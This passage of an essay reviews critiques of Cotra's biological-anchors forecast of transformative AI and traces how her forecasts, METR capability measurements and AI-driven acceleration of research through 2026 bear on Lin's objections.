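Another critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, focused on a different part of the model: its dependence on Moore's Law, the long trend of computer chips becoming more powerful for the same price. Cotra acknowledged that the price of computation had recently taken three or four years to halve, longer than her model assumed. From 2025 to 2050, a halving time of three and a half years would make computation about 140 times cheaper instead of 1,000 times.

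David Roodman, who also worked with Open Philanthropy, questioned how Cotra combined the anchors. She took a weighted average of their distributions, as though one anchor were right and the others irrelevant. If the anchors are instead rough measurements of the same quantity, a forecaster should combine them differently and would usually get a narrower range.

| Critic | Target | Effect on the date of TAI | Size |
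|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Scaling of 2020 algorithms; search space and environment for evolution | Later | Possibly far more than 30 years; no figure in FLOP |
| Yudkowsky | All comparisons with biology; omission of new paradigms | Earlier | No figure; he would discard the anchors |
| Sempere | Cost of the environment | Later | At least 5 × 10^27 FLOP added |
| Erdil | Evolution's energy budget | Later | Anchor rises to 10^45 FLOP |
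| Erdil | Luck in evolution | Later, or no change | Up to six orders of magnitude |
| Hobbhahn | Inefficiency of evolutionary search | Earlier | Anchor's weight falls to 3% |
| nostalgebraist | Dependence on Moore's Law | Later if the trend slows | Depends on the slowdown |
| Roodman | Combination of the anchors | Either | Depends on the method |

Most corrections to the evolution anchor hardly affect the headline forecast. Karnofsky noted in a comment that this anchor, taken alone, gives about a 50% chance of TAI this century. With a weight of 10%, it contributes only about five of the nearly 80 percentage points that Cotra's model gives for 2100, so even raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude would lower the forecast by at most five points. Lin's objection can lower it much more, because Cotra also used the size of this anchor to justify assigning only 10% to the possibility that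 none of the anchors is enough.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Karnofsky accepted many of the criticisms before Lin made hers. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that TAI almost certainly won't come from the kind of brute-force training Cotra modelled, that computation probably isn't the only obstacle, and that some tasks may not be learnable even with huge amounts of trial and error. He valued the method because it helped him judge which dates would be surprising.

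He gives ranges around his estimates and would have trouble understanding the reasoning of someone whose estimates fell outside them. His estimates can be compared with Cotra's forecast after raising the probability that no anchor is enough from 10% to 50%, the level a LessWrong commenter attributed to Lin.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with | Cotra's forecast with 50% on "none" |
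|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% | About 11% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% | At least 28% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% | About 44% |

The figure for 2036 assumes that Cotra's probability rises in a straight line from 10% in 2031 to 50% in 2052, and the figure for 2060 is the adjusted one for 2052. All three figures fall within Karnofsky's ranges. To get a probability below one in three by 2100, a person would have to assign more than about 62% to "none" and also rule out a new discovery this century. Someone persuaded by Lin can therefore accept Karnofsky's bounds, which supports his defence. But the bounds are too wide to resolve most of the disagreement between Lin and Cotra.

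Karnofsky's reasons are less secure than his numbers. He expected TAI by 2060 mainly because people could by then afford to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that need enormous computation for each attempt. By 2100, he argued, they could afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed, and so could re-create what natural selection achieved. Lin denies that being able to afford that much computation means people could re-create it.

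In his reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky defended a soft upper bound with an argument from Cotra's report: once people can afford one route to TAI, somebody may take that route or a cheaper one. This argument works only if the affordable route leads to TAI. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT architecture was a strong contender. He also thought the premise Yudkowsky considered probably false was probably true in a slightly modified form, and he acknowledged that this was a judgement. Lin's readers later reached the same disagreement over priors.

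An upper bound on the compute needed for TAI can matter even if nobody ever uses that much. One commenter on the reply illustrated this roughly as follows. Suppose the true requirement is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between today's largest training run and the bound. If the bound is 20 orders of magnitude away, each has a 5% chance. If it is 40 away, each has a 2.5% chance, and TAI in the near future becomes half as likely. Another commenter objected that savings of ten or more orders of magnitude usually come from a different class of algorithm, and the old bound does not predict how much compute that class needs. If the first commenter is right, Lin's attack on the evolution anchor should lower the chance of TAI in the 2030s as well as by 2100, but if the second is right, the anchor was little guide to the 2030s anyway.

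Karnofsky's other reason holds up better against Lin. He pointed out that 2060 was 40 years away and 2100 was 80 years away, longer than programmable digital computers had existed. In that time researchers could find new algorithms, collect data and work on whatever current systems failed to learn. If computation became plentiful, people would have strong incentives to remove any other obstacle. The long delay Lin could imagine is a serious problem for the 2060 estimate but a smaller one for the 2100 estimate.

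However, this reason depends little on biology. Anyone could have said in 1960 that 40 years was a long time for determined researchers. The anchors add the prediction that computation will soon stop being the main constraint, and Karnofsky also expected far more money and talent to go into AI than in the past. Both make the next 40 years more promising than the 40 after 1960, but Cotra's model does not calculate how much more.

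### Data and environments

Greghb, a commenter on Karnofsky's reply who had worked on tests for language models, raised a problem closer to Lin's. In *All of greghb's Comments + Replies*, he or she argued that suitable data and environments could be a much bigger bottleneck than computation. People had already written a vast amount of text for language models to predict, but there might be no comparable supply of data for other abilities, and greghb doubted that researchers knew what data general intelligence would need.

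Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, answered that money can usually buy data. He said a company that spends $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 trained people for five years. greghb replied that this works for translations or labelled videos, but that people notice such cases because they are the easy ones.

Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of these points. He wrote that data and environments were plausibly a major obstacle to TAI and that Cotra's report would be "a lot stronger if it had more to say about this". He thought this objection was stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had focused on, but he still supported Cotra's overall estimates because he expected companies to shift their efforts to data once computation was plentiful.

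This concession only partly covers Lin's objection. greghb was mostly asking what current methods would learn from, while Lin was asking what a rerun of evolution would need. She didn't expect the environment to be a technological bottleneck. Karnofsky guessed that a fairly simple environment might do, since much of the challenge in human surroundings came from competition with other humans, and AIs could compete with one another without a detailed copy of the ancient Earth. If he is right, Sempere's low estimates of the computation needed are nearer the truth than the high ones, but Lin's objection about the search space would still be unanswered.

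## What have Cotra's updates and AI progress since 2022 done to Lin's objections?

In August 2022, four months after Lin wrote her review, Cotra moved her own forecast about ten years earlier. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra 2022) she gave TAI a 35% chance by 2036 and moved the other dates as follows:

| Probability of TAI | Date in 2020 | Date in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
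| 10% | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% | About 2064 | About 2050 |

Cotra's update came out before Lin posted her review on LessWrong and doesn't address it. Most of Cotra's reasons for updating concern things Lin had not disputed.

The most important reason was that Cotra lowered her bar for TAI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce models that could do the rest. For example, if researchers are ten years from building an AI scientist and AI makes their field progress ten times faster, they will build it in one year.

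The lower bar also led Cotra to shorten the horizon length, H. She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, as people do. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that models could do this, or that training them to do it would take less compute than she had thought. But she now doubted that the first transformative models would need the ability, since a model that writes AI code can mostly use skills close to its training data. Efficient learning is a plausible candidate for Lin's special sauce, and Cotra dropped the requirement without showing that current methods could meet it.

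She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and she expected commercial success to attract more money for research. Some evidence pointed the other way. The 2022 Chinchilla result implied that training data should grow in proportion to model size, faster than she had assumed, and companies had made less commercial use of language models than she had expected.

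Only one of Cotra's reasons for updating directly concerns Lin's first objection. Her model had assumed an 80% chance that the techniques of 2020 would produce TAI with a large but not astronomical amount of computation. The 80% is the combined weight of the five anchors that require less computation than the evolution anchor. Deep learning did not "hit a wall" in the following two years, which modestly raised her confidence.

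A modest increase seems right. Suppose, for illustration, that if current methods lack something essential, there was a 20% chance of this becoming obvious between 2020 and 2022. Someone who started at 50% on a missing ingredient should then move to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

Cotra's update moves the forecast in the opposite direction from Lin's review but doesn't answer Lin's objections. Cotra also left a 40% chance that TAI would arrive after 2050 or never. She wrote that if most of the reasoning behind her early dates was wrong, her probability would climb very slowly from then on, which is roughly the future Lin had in mind.

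### Cotra's forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Cotra's later forecasts use several milestones, so they are hard to compare exactly with her 2020 median. In an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, her reply implied a 25% chance of reaching a milestone somewhat short of TAI by 2028, with a median of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model gave about a 5% chance of TAI itself by 2028. She also said that she now deferred heavily on timelines to engineers with more hands-on experience of AI systems, including those at METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do.

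In October 2025, Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she expected AI to outperform the best human experts at every task they can do remotely "probably in the early 2030s". In *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026), she proposed a more demanding milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and grow without any humans, and thought it plausible within five to ten years.

By then she worked at METR, and some of her forecasts were already proving too low. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. In January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated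 AI capabilities again* (Cotra 2026), she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, and thought this was much more likely to happen within three to five years.

In her 2026 posts, Cotra argues from the tasks that models complete and the pace of research at AI companies, so a critic now has different claims to dispute. In 2022 Lin could point out that nobody knew what a much larger model would be able to do, but by 2026 METR could test some of those models.

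### Why the 2020 date was too late

In early 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, looked back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He concluded that most of its assumptions had held up but its forecast date was about twenty years too late. The main error was in effective compute, the computation used for training adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

His figures come from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared real data from Epoch AI with the forecasts of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model in 2023. The first figure in the table below is implied by their other two. The last row gives the number of years, calculated as 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth.

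| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time to grow by twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly twelve orders of magnitude less than the middle of Cotra's distribution. Starting from 2020, the two rates would close that gap by 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow. Correcting only the rate for algorithms would shorten the 22 years to about 13, which means that parameter accounts for most of the error. Davidson's model gave 2030 when Crox ran it with Epoch AI's numbers.

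Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and Cotra had based her rate of improvement on an easy image-recognition benchmark.

Alexander also judged her critics:

- **Yudkowsky** had expected a change of paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander saw no such change by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that TAI would come before 2050 either way, because deep learning would pay off quickly or somebody would find something better. Alexander thought this basically right.
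- **nostalgebraist** was wrong to make so much of Moore's Law. He was "spiritually correct" that a complicated model can depend on one or two guesses, and he had named algorithmic progress as one of them.
- **Marius Hobbhahn** correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, with the benefit of two more years of data. He had also warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for important variables where it needed ranges.

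Alexander doesn't discuss Lin, but his findings support her view that Cotra's assumption of steady algorithmic progress was a weak point. However, correcting it brought the forecast date forward, whereas Lin had feared a long delay.

The same figures make it harder to claim that scaling alone was enough. An algorithm that becomes three times more efficient every year becomes about 730 times more efficient in six years. The models of 2026 use much-improved versions of the methods of 2020, and nobody has run the experiment Cotra described, in which researchers keep the old architectures and add only computation and data.

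### How far current methods have gone

Still, these descendants have become much more capable. By Cotra's count, METR's test suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

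METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

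In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), Cotra explained why doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than twice the research work. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computation. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation is fixed, the work must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she guessed that the figure was now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

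This looks a lot like the route to TAI that Cotra described in 2022, but it hasn't yet reached the bar she set then, automation that speeds up AI progress "manyfold". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of the acceleration they now inferred from METR's report. Davidson also made a "strong update towards shorter timelines" in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026).

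These forecasts are less independent than they look, because all of them rely heavily on METR's assessment of one company. They also remain untested, since TAI has not arrived. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes AI's continued trouble running a business among its evidence, and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible. In March Cotra thought AI was still worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity, and someone with Lin's views could fairly call these the missing ingredient.

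But progress of this kind should change that person's mind considerably. Lin never said exactly what current methods would fail to do, so no prediction of that kind has failed, but she did expect TAI to need a new paradigm. Suppose that results like those of 2026 were only a fifth as likely if current methods lacked something essential as if they didn't. Someone who began 50% sure that something was missing should then drop to about 17%, and someone who began 90% sure should drop to about 64%. The factor of five is a guess, but Lin's doubts would be as strong as they were in 2022 only if it were close to one.

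### Written reasoning as a form of memory

Lin was arguably partly right about what was missing, since she had pointed out that plain feedforward networks lack memory. Alexander identifies one break in the trend of AI abilities since 2020, which came around 2024, when time horizons began to grow faster with the invention of "test-time compute", which lets a model do more computation while it answers.

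Models do this largely by writing out their reasoning. To add two long numbers, a model can write down one digit of the answer and the carry, read them back, and work out the next digit. Each pass through the network still has a limited length, but the written text stores the intermediate results, and the model can make as many passes as it has room to write. The text serves as the kind of working memory that Lin noticed was missing from feedforward regression, though this comparison is an inference that neither she nor Alexander makes.

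Teams of AI agents may be able to extend the idea to much longer projects. Cotra suggested in March 2026 that most year-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks. If so, some agents could divide up the work and others could do the parts, and because they would share records, no single agent would have to keep the whole project in mind. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, but she thought it might work surprisingly well for many projects.

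This only partly vindicates Lin. The transformers of 2020 could already take their own earlier words as input, so written reasoning made better use of an existing ability and didn't require a new architecture. It may also explain less of the recent progress than people assumed. 80,000 Hours lists among the year's lessons that "inference scaling", another name for test-time compute, "wasn't as big as believed". If written reasoning does count as special sauce, researchers found it about four years after GPT-3. This would support Lin's view that an ingredient was missing, but count against her suggestion that finding it could take decades.

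### Why the evolution objection remains untested

None of this is much evidence for or against Lin's second objection, that researchers could not rerun evolution even with 10^41 FLOP because they don't know which designs to search. (Astral Codex Ten's retrospective gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.) Nobody has had enough compute to try. If the compute used in training runs grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020, it will reach 10^41 FLOP around 2052. More efficient algorithms for training language models would not necessarily reduce the compute needed for an evolutionary search.

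The objection now matters less to the forecast. Alexander found that the model's dates barely change if one removes every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. Evolution mattered mainly as a fallback in case the routes that need less computation failed, and those routes now look more promising than they did in 2022. If they lead to TAI, Lin's criticism of Cotra's 90% confidence in the fallback could be entirely correct without TAI arriving any later. The missing search space will again be a good reason to doubt that more computation would be enough if those routes stall.

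Lin seems to have made no public statement about timelines since the LessWrong discussion, so it is unclear whether the past four years of progress have changed her mind.
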